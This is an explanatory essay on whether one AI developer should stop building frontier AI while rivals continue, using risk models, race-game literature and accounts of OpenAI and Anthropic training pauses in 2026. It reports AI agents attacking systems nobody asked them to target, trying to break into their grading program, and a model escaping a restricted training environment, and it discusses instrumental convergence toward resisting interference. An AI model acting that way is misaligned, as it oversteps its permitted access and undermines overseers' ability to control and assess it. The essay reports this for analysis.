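# The many-revolvers objection: should one AI developer stop if its rivals will not?

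## The Russian roulette comparison and the objection to it

In Russian roulette a player loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at their own head and pulls the trigger. Critics of the AI industry often compare building advanced AI to this game, except that the gun points at everybody. The many-revolvers objection is that one AI company cannot end the danger by stopping, as a roulette player can by putting the gun down. Its rivals would keep working, and a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the people who had stopped. Some companies go further and argue that a careful developer should keep building AI, since less careful developers would otherwise take its place.

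### What frontier developers build

A frontier developer is a company or state programme that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They build what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and code, making images or answering expert questions in science. A model is a vast collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Engineers design the training, but they do not write the resulting behaviour, which sometimes surprises them. Developers increasingly run their models as agents, giving them a goal and letting them take a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision.

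California's Senate Bill 53, a law of September 2025, defines some of these terms numerically. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be one of three types: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

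The roulette comparison is about outcomes that affect far more than fifty people, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The many-revolvers objection also gets most of its force from these outcomes. If the worst a company could cause were a local accident, stopping would at least spare the people its own product would have hurt. Stopping starts to look pointless only when any one developer's failure could harm everyone, including the customers and staff of the company that stopped.

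### Why some of the builders are afraid

The fear centres on misalignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and as misaligned if it pursues unintended ones. Loss of control happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. Misalignment and loss of control are related but distinct, because strong enough safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control.

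Misalignment comes in degrees. In the worst cases so far, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, a model exploits a loophole, conceals information or breaks one instruction to satisfy another because doing so advances a goal it was given or has learned. The most extreme case would be a model with a lasting objective incompatible with human safety, but CSIS notes that no study has yet shown such an objective in a deployed frontier model.

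According to the usual argument, an AI with an unintended goal could cause human extinction without hating anyone. An agent that pursues almost any goal with enough skill has reason to acquire resources, keep itself running and resist interference, because these help it achieve the goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. If the agent is also better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, they may be unable to correct it once it has begun. The worry is older than the AI industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, often cites a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control.

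The worry became more concrete in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and he adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at his own company. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he argues that an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage.

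In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two firms of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He rated the danger from current models as low. His estimate of the risk within a decade is one informed person's judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

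The published experiments are less dramatic than the estimates. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight traits that would matter for loss of control, among them strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without help. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. Most of the positive findings came from artificial set-ups, and no study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. Three of the six researchers, including the lead author, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023, so the group was hardly inclined to dismiss the danger. They were rating the quality of evidence about models available up to mid-2025, so their judgment neither supports nor contradicts Hubinger's figure.

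Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that some sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. Admitting that one's employer has no plan would be an odd way to promote a share sale, but the suspicion is a fair reason not to take the companies' numbers on trust. Anyone who thinks the danger is negligible can ignore both the roulette comparison and the objection to it, because both assume that the danger is substantial.

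### Russell's version of the game

Russell gave the comparison its best-known recent form in February 2026, at an international AI summit in New Delhi. He has worked on AI for more than 40 years and co-wrote its standard textbook. In an interview in Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he said that governments which let private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty". He warned that human civilisation could end up as collateral damage while AI systems took control.

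Russell's players stake the lives of people who never agreed to play, whereas an ordinary Russian roulette player chooses to risk only their own. Coxon made much the same complaint from inside the industry. According to The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he called the race to superintelligence a "hubristic gamble" that employees of a private company had no business starting over their internal chat.

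One round in six chambers is a chance of about 17 per cent, which is within the range of 10 to 50 per cent that Russell attributes to the heads of AI companies. The fixed number of chambers is more open to dispute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology. This complaint is separate from the many-revolvers objection, since it would apply even if there were only one gun. It also doesn't settle the question of consent, because a player who finds a revolver with more chambers has better odds but still has not asked anyone's permission. The many-revolvers objection does depend on the complaint in one respect. If every gun carried the same fixed odds, no player could reduce the risk by being careful, and the argument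 for leaving a gun with a careful player would fail.

In the same New Delhi interview, Russell said he believed each of the chief executives of the main AI companies "wants to disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally", because investors would fire them. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, adds that competitors would quickly take the place of any company that stood down. That summer Russell described the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, reports that Russell imagined a company head who refused to release another system until someone had worked out how to control it. The company would go out of business, the investors would fire its head, and "no good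 would come of it".

The man who made the comparison famous also supplied the fact that its opponents rely on. His evidence about what the executives want is partly hearsay from private conversations, and it does not fully match the published position of at least one of them, Amodei. Gardels quotes him as saying that Amodei wanted to stop if everyone else would. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", and asked for a slower pace instead.

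Russell's remark combines three separate claims. The first, that investors would fire a chief executive who tried to stop, concerns what one person can do. If the replacement carries on, the company has not stopped, so the case does not show what its stopping would achieve. The second, that competitors would overtake the company, concerns what it stands to lose. Only the third, that no good would come of stopping, addresses whether the public would be safer, and Russell offered it as an aside.

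Russell therefore demanded that governments act. He told an Indian broadcaster that same month that they should look at the risks and set acceptable levels for each kind of consequence. In his view, a player's inability to end the game alone is a reason for someone with authority over all the players to end it.

### The objection step by step

Other people draw a different conclusion from the same trap. Written out, their reasoning runs:

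1. If one developer stops, its rivals will continue.
2. While the rivals continue, the danger to everyone is as great as before.
3. The developer that would stop is more careful than those that would not.
4. Therefore that developer should continue.

Anthropic is the company most closely associated with this reasoning. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave reasons of this kind in February 2026, when it withdrew a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Coxon summed up his former colleagues' attitude as a belief that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. Amodei gives a more favourable version, in which a company that builds carefully, publishes its safety methods and gets rivals to copy them can leave the world with less risk than if the company did not exist.

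He has an obvious interest in that being true. Karpf, who has spent years criticizing the manifestos of technology executives, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race while its chief executive was writing about how to slow it. An argument that the speaker's firm should stay in business may still be sound, but it needs support from people who do not own shares in the firm.

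For the objection to work, its second premise must be that the total danger does not fall when one developer stops. Some danger remains while anyone is still playing, but that alone would not make stopping pointless, since two loaded guns are less dangerous than three. Whether the total danger falls depends on probabilities and on how rivals react, and the existence of rivals is not enough to settle either.

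The first two premises together give the futility claim, that one developer's stopping would not lower the total risk. Adding the third premise gives the careful-developer argument, that stopping would raise the total risk because less careful developers would replace a more careful one. People often mistakenly move from one to the other in a single sentence.

Suppose four equally careless companies together create a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe (the figures are invented). One of them closes. Its engineers, customers and computer chips go to the other three, which speed up just enough to keep the chance at 20 per cent. The closure achieved nothing, so the futility claim is true in this case. The careful-developer argument is false, because the company that closed was no more careful than the others and the risk did not rise. That argument would be true only if the company's caution had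 been holding the total risk down, so that its closure raised the chance of catastrophe to, say, 25 per cent.

The careful-developer argument does imply the futility claim, because if stopping would raise the risk, it would not lower it. The careful-developer argument is therefore the harder of the two to establish. Even the most careful company adds some danger by taking part, so a defender of the argument has to show both that the company is more careful than its rivals and that this care makes enough difference to outweigh the danger it adds.

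The futility claim, that "it would happen anyway," is easier to defend but supports much less. If the risk is the same whether a company stays or leaves, safety gives it no reason to do either. The company has to decide on other grounds, such as the revenue, the good its products might do, and whether the people involved want to take part at all.

Even if all its premises are granted, the full argument applies only to a single developer's decision. It does not answer Russell's complaint about consent, since people who never agreed to face one gun have not agreed to face several. It also does not apply to a joint halt, because the first premise is false if the rivals stop too. A person can therefore accept every step and still campaign for a treaty or a law. The four steps are also consistent with Coxon's belief that no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government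 intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Someone who opposes even an agreed halt needs further reasons, and Amodei gives three: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first is the many-revolvers objection applied to governments, with an added doubt about whether all of them would keep an agreement. The other two don't depend on rivals, so they would have to persuade us even if Anthropic were the only AI developer in the world.

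## How much risk remains when one developer stops

The objection's second premise is that the danger to everyone stays just as great when one developer stops. Whether this is true depends on how the risks from different developers combine. They might add up, like separate guns. They might all come from one flaw that every developer shares. Or the first developer to build a powerful enough AI might determine the outcome. Nobody can yet measure any of these risks, so the percentages in the worked examples are only illustrations.

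### Separate guns

Suppose five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.95⁵, or about 77.4 per cent, which leaves about a 22.6 per cent chance of catastrophe. For n developers with a risk of p each, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls by about 4 points, or nearly a fifth, to 18.5 per cent. This removes most of the 5 per cent risk the developer was responsible for, so the futility claim fails here. The other 1 point or so remains because in some cases somebody else would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

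A defender of the futility claim can reply that others will fill the gap, as in the earlier example of the four careless companies. To bring the total risk back to 22.6 per cent, the risk from each of the four remaining developers would have to rise from 5 per cent to about 6.2 per cent. The futility claim is also closer to true when the other developers are more dangerous. With five developers at 50 per cent each, one exit lowers the total only from 96.9 to 93.8 per cent.

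The careful-developer argument is weak here. If a careful company carries a 2 per cent risk and each of its four rivals carries 5 per cent, the total risk is 20.2 per cent if the careful company keeps developing AI and 18.5 per cent if it stops. To justify continuing, the company would have to reduce each rival's risk from 5 per cent to about 4.5. Amodei makes a claim of this kind when he hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety methods.

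*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify that an advanced AI system is safe, applies this formula to separate AI subsystems in one deployment. It calls the formula naive, partly because people may notice a failed attempt at catastrophe and react. A failure at one company could likewise make the others react. Suppose each of the five developers also has a 20 per cent chance of a failure that people catch in time, and that any such failure makes everyone stop for good. If the developers take their turns one after another, the total risk is 15.3 per cent instead of 22.6, and one developer's exit removes only 1.6 percentage points. However, Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that "warning shots" will fail to slow the race, since the winner still takes everything.

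*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more elaborate model that also adds up the labs' separate dangers. Three equally matched labs race through the last stage before superhuman AI, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. When one of them almost stops its capability research, the chance falls to 57 per cent. Most of the fall comes from removing that lab's own danger, since the chance would have dropped to about 61 per cent even if its rivals had carried on at full speed. Gan borrowed the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the fall means little, but its direction counts against the futility claim. Even so, the lone lab achieved only 27 per cent of what the same restriction would achieve if it bound all three.

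### A flaw that every developer shares

Frontier developers train similar models in similar ways, so they may all share the same risk. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that current safety methods fail once AI becomes capable enough, and that if they do, they fail for every developer who gets that far. The total risk is then 10 per cent whether there are five developers or one. It is as though every player's revolver had the bullet in the same chamber. One company's exit lowers the risk only if all the others stop too.

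Five developers with independent risks of 10 per cent each would create a total risk of 41 per cent. If they all share the same flaw, the total is only 10 per cent, but one developer can't reduce it by stopping. The futility claim is correct in this case, but the careful-developer argument is still wrong, because the risk is 10 per cent whether the careful company stays or goes. Staying would help only if the company found the flaw, or a cure for it, and persuaded the others to act.

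Real risks are probably a mixture. If the five developers face the 10 per cent risk of a shared flaw and, even without that flaw, each carries a separate 5 per cent risk, the total risk is 30.4 per cent. If one developer stops, the total falls by 3.7 points to 26.7 per cent, almost as large a fall as when all the risks are separate. A shared flaw makes stopping useless only if it accounts for nearly all of the danger.

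*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a closely related case, in which disaster strikes when the technology crosses some unknown threshold. Only the leader's progress affects the risk, so a company in second place, however close behind, removes no danger directly by stopping. If the leader stops, the next company takes the lead and reaches the same level later, so the risk is only delayed.

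### One decisive system

The careful-developer argument works best if the first sufficiently powerful AI decides the outcome for everybody. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Teams can move faster by skimping on safety, one team finishes first, and the chance of disaster depends entirely on how careful that team was. The losing teams add no danger of their own, however reckless they were, because their systems don't affect the outcome.

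Suppose the careful developer has a probability w of winning if it stays in the race, and its system would carry a risk c. Its rivals' systems would carry a higher risk, r. If the careful developer stays, the total risk is wc + (1 − w)r. If it leaves, a less careful rival is certain to win, so the total risk rises to r. With a 40 per cent chance of winning, a risk of 5 per cent for the careful developer and 10 per cent for its rivals, the total risk is 8 per cent if it stays and 10 per cent if it leaves. Leaving therefore increases the risk by 2 percentage points.

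This result assumes that the rivals are equally dangerous whether or not the careful developer is racing against them. They may not be. Race pressure is the extra risk that rivals accept because another competitor is in the race. Call it d, so that a rival carries a risk of r + d while the careful developer stays and r after it has gone. Staying now gives wc + (1 − w)(r + d), and it is the safer choice only if

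w(r − c) > (1 − w)d.

The left side is the risk the careful developer removes by sometimes winning. The right side is the risk it adds by hurrying its rivals, counted only in the cases where one of them wins. With the same figures as before, the two sides are equal when d is 3.3 points. If the careful developer's presence raises its rivals' risk by 5 points, to 15 per cent, the total risk if it stays is 11 per cent, and it would do less harm by leaving.

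The table shows how much race pressure, in percentage points, it takes to cancel the benefit of staying.

| Careful developer's chance of winning | Rivals 2 points riskier | Rivals 5 points riskier | Rivals 8 points riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |

If the safety gap between the careful developer and its rivals doubles, staying in the race can add twice as much race pressure before it increases the overall risk. If the developer's chance of winning doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, that limit becomes almost 2.7 times as high, because the developer wins more often and its rivals have fewer chances to do damage. The chance of winning therefore affects the answer most, and a company far behind the leaders has hardly any case for staying, however careful it is.

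The argument is most likely to go wrong on the safety gap, though. Outsiders can roughly guess who is ahead, but the gap is the difference between two probabilities that nobody can measure. If it is zero, the argument fails however likely the developer is to win.

Race pressure could easily add more than a few percentage points to the risk. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing labs and 75 per cent with three, although Gan set up the comparison so that an extra lab adds danger only by changing how fast the labs go. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams raise the risk in their model unless each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn conclude in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from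 safety to speed. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms might keep racing even when they expect the prize to be worth less than nothing, because a catastrophe would hit them whether they raced or not and racing at least gives them a chance to win.

These results come from equations, and their size depends on the inputs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with people, who often chose the unsafe option even when their private risk from doing so could reach 90 per cent. Volunteers in a game differ greatly from a company's board, but the finding in the title matters for the formula. If falling behind makes competitors reckless, a careful developer that pulls ahead improves its own chance of winning but also increases the race pressure on everybody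 else.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found a similar effect when they modelled subsidies for computing power. Giving cheaper computing to the player who fears disaster more can lead its rival to cut so many corners that helping the riskier player would have been better. If the subsidy is so large that the rival cannot compete, the outcome is safe. Players in the model cannot leave the race, so it does not directly test what happens when one stops. But it suggests that a developer with only a narrow lead has weak grounds for claiming that its presence protects people.

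### Which picture is right

A careful company should stop if each developer's risk is separate and its rivals do not react. If the risks all come from a shared flaw, its choice makes no difference to the risk. If the first system is decisive, the company may do good by continuing. Much of the disagreement about stopping therefore comes from which of these cases authors have in mind, and they usually adopt one as a starting assumption. Tan assumes that the first company to build an AI with general human abilities gains overwhelming dominance. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps the assumption from Armstrong and colleagues that only the winner's safety matters.

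Unusually, Jensen and colleagues compare two cases. In their base case, each player poses a separate risk, and in the alternative, only the winner poses a risk. They measured how safety-conscious a player was by how hard it believed safety was to achieve. Helping the more safety-conscious player was reliably better than helping its rival only in the winner-only case, and only if the rival thought safety was far easier to achieve. With separate risks, even a very large difference in attitude was not enough. An advocate of the careful-developer argument who does not say which case they assume has left out its main premise.

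Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, come closer to describing separate guns. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that several powers gambling in this way would amount to "global Russian roulette", and add that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already disputed the idea that the first system would be decisive. They argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in several independent ways, and that a developer who has learned to control its own system has dealt with only one of them. For example, people might prevent catastrophic misuse for some time, but it could still happen later. If so, a careful winner would have to stay careful, and keep everyone else from causing a disaster, long after winning.

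Some evidence could show whether the developers' risks are separate or come from a shared flaw. If one developer's model does something dangerous because of a shared flaw, we should expect the same trouble in its rivals' models, but if the risks are separate, the incident gives us no information about those models. Events in the summer of 2026 offer a little support for a shared flaw, since Amodei reported that milder incidents similar to the attack by OpenAI's agents had happened at Anthropic. Researchers could learn more by running identical tests on several companies' models and checking whether a repair that works on one also works on the others.

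Whether the first system would be decisive depends on how long its developer stays ahead. It might be decisive if AI speeds up AI research so much that rivals can never catch up. But if rivals keep catching up within months, several companies will have systems of similar power, and each can add its own danger. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about how long a lead would last. Some expect one state to gain a decisive advantage, while others expect espionage to eliminate any advantage quickly.

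The remaining risk may also depend on the type of danger. A company that lets a terrorist use its model to design a pathogen has made a mistake that its rivals need not repeat. But if a model learns to deceive its trainers, the cause may be a weakness in the way everyone trains models. If so, the claim that stopping is futile would be much stronger for loss of control than for misuse.

### What a delay is worth

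None of these totals reflect when a dangerous attempt would happen. A company that cannot prevent an attempt may still delay it by stopping, for instance if it is ahead and its rivals need time to catch up.

If a year's delay does nothing to reduce the 10 per cent risk from the shared flaw, everybody still gets an extra year of life in the one case in ten that ends in catastrophe. With about eight billion people alive, the expected gain is some 800 million years of life. In the other nine cases, everybody waits a year longer for the benefits of the technology. Counting only that year, the delay is worthwhile if those benefits would have made the year less than about 11 per cent better. Anyone who expects AI to cure major diseases will think the benefits would far exceed that threshold, since people who die during the delay would miss the cure.

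Delay can also reduce the number of attempts without making any single attempt safer. Governments might use the extra year to agree on a halt, or researchers might discover the flaw. If a year of testing has a 30 per cent chance of exposing the flaw when there is one, and exposure would make every developer hold off, the total risk falls from 10 to 7 per cent.

If safety research progresses in the meantime, later attempts also become safer. This weakens the careful-developer argument even if the first system is decisive. In the example without race pressure, the total risk was 8 per cent if the careful developer stayed. If its exit delays the first system long enough for its rivals to reduce their risk from 10 per cent to 7, leaving is safer.

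The opposite could happen too. The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that nobody can rationally pause while a rival might secretly reach a decisive AI first. A commenter replied that humans might not be the winners, and that a pause buys time for this danger to shrink, which would lower r. The original poster answered that pauses favour cheats, who are likely to be the most reckless developers, so delay would raise r by changing who wins. Both effects could be real, and neither person offered evidence about which is larger.

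In Gan's model, the benefit of delay comes entirely from safety learning. If all three racing labs slow down enough to arrive a month later, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 73. Without safety learning, delay raises the risk, because the world spends longer exposed to dangerous systems. Gan chose the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 per cent to 40, a target taken from the AI Futures Project's judgement about a strict safety regime. This rate is an assumption, so the model provides no evidence that safety research is that productive.

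The further AI capability has outrun safety, the longer a delay must be to be useful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the danger as growing with the gap between the most advanced system and a safety level that rises at its own steady pace. If safety advances half as fast as a racing developer, and the leader is ahead of safety by a year's worth of racing, everyone would have to pause for two years for safety to catch up, and existing systems would remain dangerous during the pause.

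In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make this case against delay in general. They argue that when a risky technology already exists, faster progress can reduce the total danger by bringing protective technology sooner and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner had earlier urged the United States to race for superintelligence, so he is not neutral, but the argument holds if most of the danger lies in systems that people already use. Hubinger, however, judges that current models pose little danger. If he is right, a pause that began now would expose people to very little risk while safety research caught up.

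## What one developer's pause does to the speed of AI progress

The first premise of the many-revolvers objection is that rivals carry on when one developer stops. They usually do, but their speed may change. They can speed up if they gain customers and chips, or slow down if they no longer have a leader to copy. The pausing company may also lose much less time than the pause lasts. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of their work, for periods from eleven days to at least six weeks, which provides a first, limited test of the premise.

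### The lead sets a limit

A developer's lead is how long it could pause before its nearest rival caught up. Suppose the leading company is 12 months away from building a dangerous system and its nearest rival is 15 months away. If the leader stops for good and the rival carries on as before, this delays the system by three months. A six-week pause delays it by six weeks. The delay cannot exceed the lead unless the rival slows down too.

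The length of the delay can depend heavily on how the rival reacts. If the rival picks up the leader's customers, engineers and chips and works 25 per cent faster as a result, it does its 15 months of work in 12 and the delay disappears. With a bigger boost, the system would arrive sooner than if the leader had never stopped. But if the rival works 10 per cent more slowly without a leader to learn from, it needs almost 17 months, and the delay grows to more than four and a half months.

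The speed increase a rival needs to cancel the delay equals the lead divided by the time the leader had left, which here is three months out of 12, or 25 per cent. If the leader had had three years left, an increase of about 8 per cent would have been enough. If it had had three months left, the rival would have had to double its speed. Rivals can therefore make up for an early stop much more easily than for a late one.

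### What rivals gain and lose

A company that pauses training can go on selling the models it already has, so it loses customers slowly, as those models fall behind. OpenAI still had plenty of customers after its first pause in the summer of 2026. By 11 September, people were using its new model, Astra, so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. However, the pause had not affected anything customers were using, and the people OpenAI turned away could go to a rival.

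Staff need not leave either. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a pausing company should move people to alignment research and product work instead of dismissing them. Some would presumably still leave for a company that let them train frontier models. Others might join the pausing company. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and Coxon left Anthropic because it was racing.

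Investors are harder to predict. Russell expects them to fire a chief executive who stops, but they seem to tolerate smaller sacrifices. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, and the company still went public in November 2026. This is weak evidence of how shareholders would treat a complete halt.

Chips reach rivals only if the pausing company sells them, rents them out or cancels its orders. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that gives a rough idea of what they would be worth:

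software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. A rival that gained 10 per cent more computing for research, with the same amount of labour, would make software progress about 4 per cent faster. It would need 64 per cent more computing to get the 25 per cent boost that cancelled the delay in the example. The formula leaves out the benefit of bigger training runs, so it understates the value of extra computing. Even so, a rival would have to take over a large amount of computing, or many researchers as well, to make up for the leader's absence.

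When a leader stops, its followers also lose a source of progress. One way they learn from the leader is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The same reasoning applies to any rival that copies. But the effect starts late, since a follower can keep copying the leader's last model until it has caught up. Amodei, who heads a leading company, admits the reverse, that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

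It is less clear whether rivals would feel less hurried. In the race experiment described earlier, players took more risks when they fell behind, so a rival that is catching up might take fewer. Decker (2026) expects the opposite in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford expensive precautions, so if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would adopt riskier strategies. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. Neither argument includes evidence of how real companies behaved after a rival paused.

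After a temporary pause, the company may also catch up quickly by using ideas its researchers developed in the meantime and anything its rivals have published. The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines how unused resources, which it calls overhangs, could affect the top speed of later progress. For example, if chips keep accumulating while software does not improve, new software will have more chips to run on when work resumes.

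Some pauses may not delay a company. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A company that moved more steadily might avoid such setbacks and reach the same capabilities just as soon. That would reassure a company worried about losing its place, but the world would gain no extra time from restraint that didn't slow the company down.

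### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could execute code or reach the internet, then let individual projects resume as it judged them safe. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a further restriction on 7 August. The company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was able to attack well-defended systems without human help, so it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules.

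The best-known part of the pause became public on 18 August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The halt covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company said it had used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many projects involving Astra.

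During the pause, OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. Astra itself was on sale by early September. The new safeguards may slow the company for longer than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it, and says its security work has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

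The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards and expected to pause again as AI developed. A later OpenAI document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

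This pause was shorter but broader. According to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), it covered training and evaluation of the newest models and any internal use of them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept running. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape took place and planned to start a new one, so it may have lost more than eleven days of progress.

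Anthropic did not follow the first pause with one of its own. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report days before OpenAI's August announcement and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. After the announcement, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither company was stopping.

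By late September Anthropic had slowed some of its work. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. The report describes these steps as a response to the escape of Anthropic's own models, so they are weak evidence that one company's pause leads another to slow down. No rival announced that it was speeding up, but a company taking advantage of the pause would have had little reason to announce it.

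These episodes are a poor test of what would happen if a company really stopped. OpenAI kept its staff, chips and customers, and everyone expected it to resume, so its rivals had little to take over and little time to do it. The episodes do show that a leading developer can halt important work for a couple of weeks without losing its place in the industry.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his main reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls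 for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, and that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

Research continued while the training run was on hold. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend this time on later training stages anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be so serious that someone inside the company would expose it. Both could be partly right, since a company can postpone one run and still use the freed chips for other useful work.

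Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. That research can continue with the previous model during the wait. The experiment is meant as a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait from every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

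It is too early to see how rivals will respond. According to another commenter, OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn. If so, the two delays leave the companies' relative positions roughly unchanged but set both back.

### How much time the steps buy

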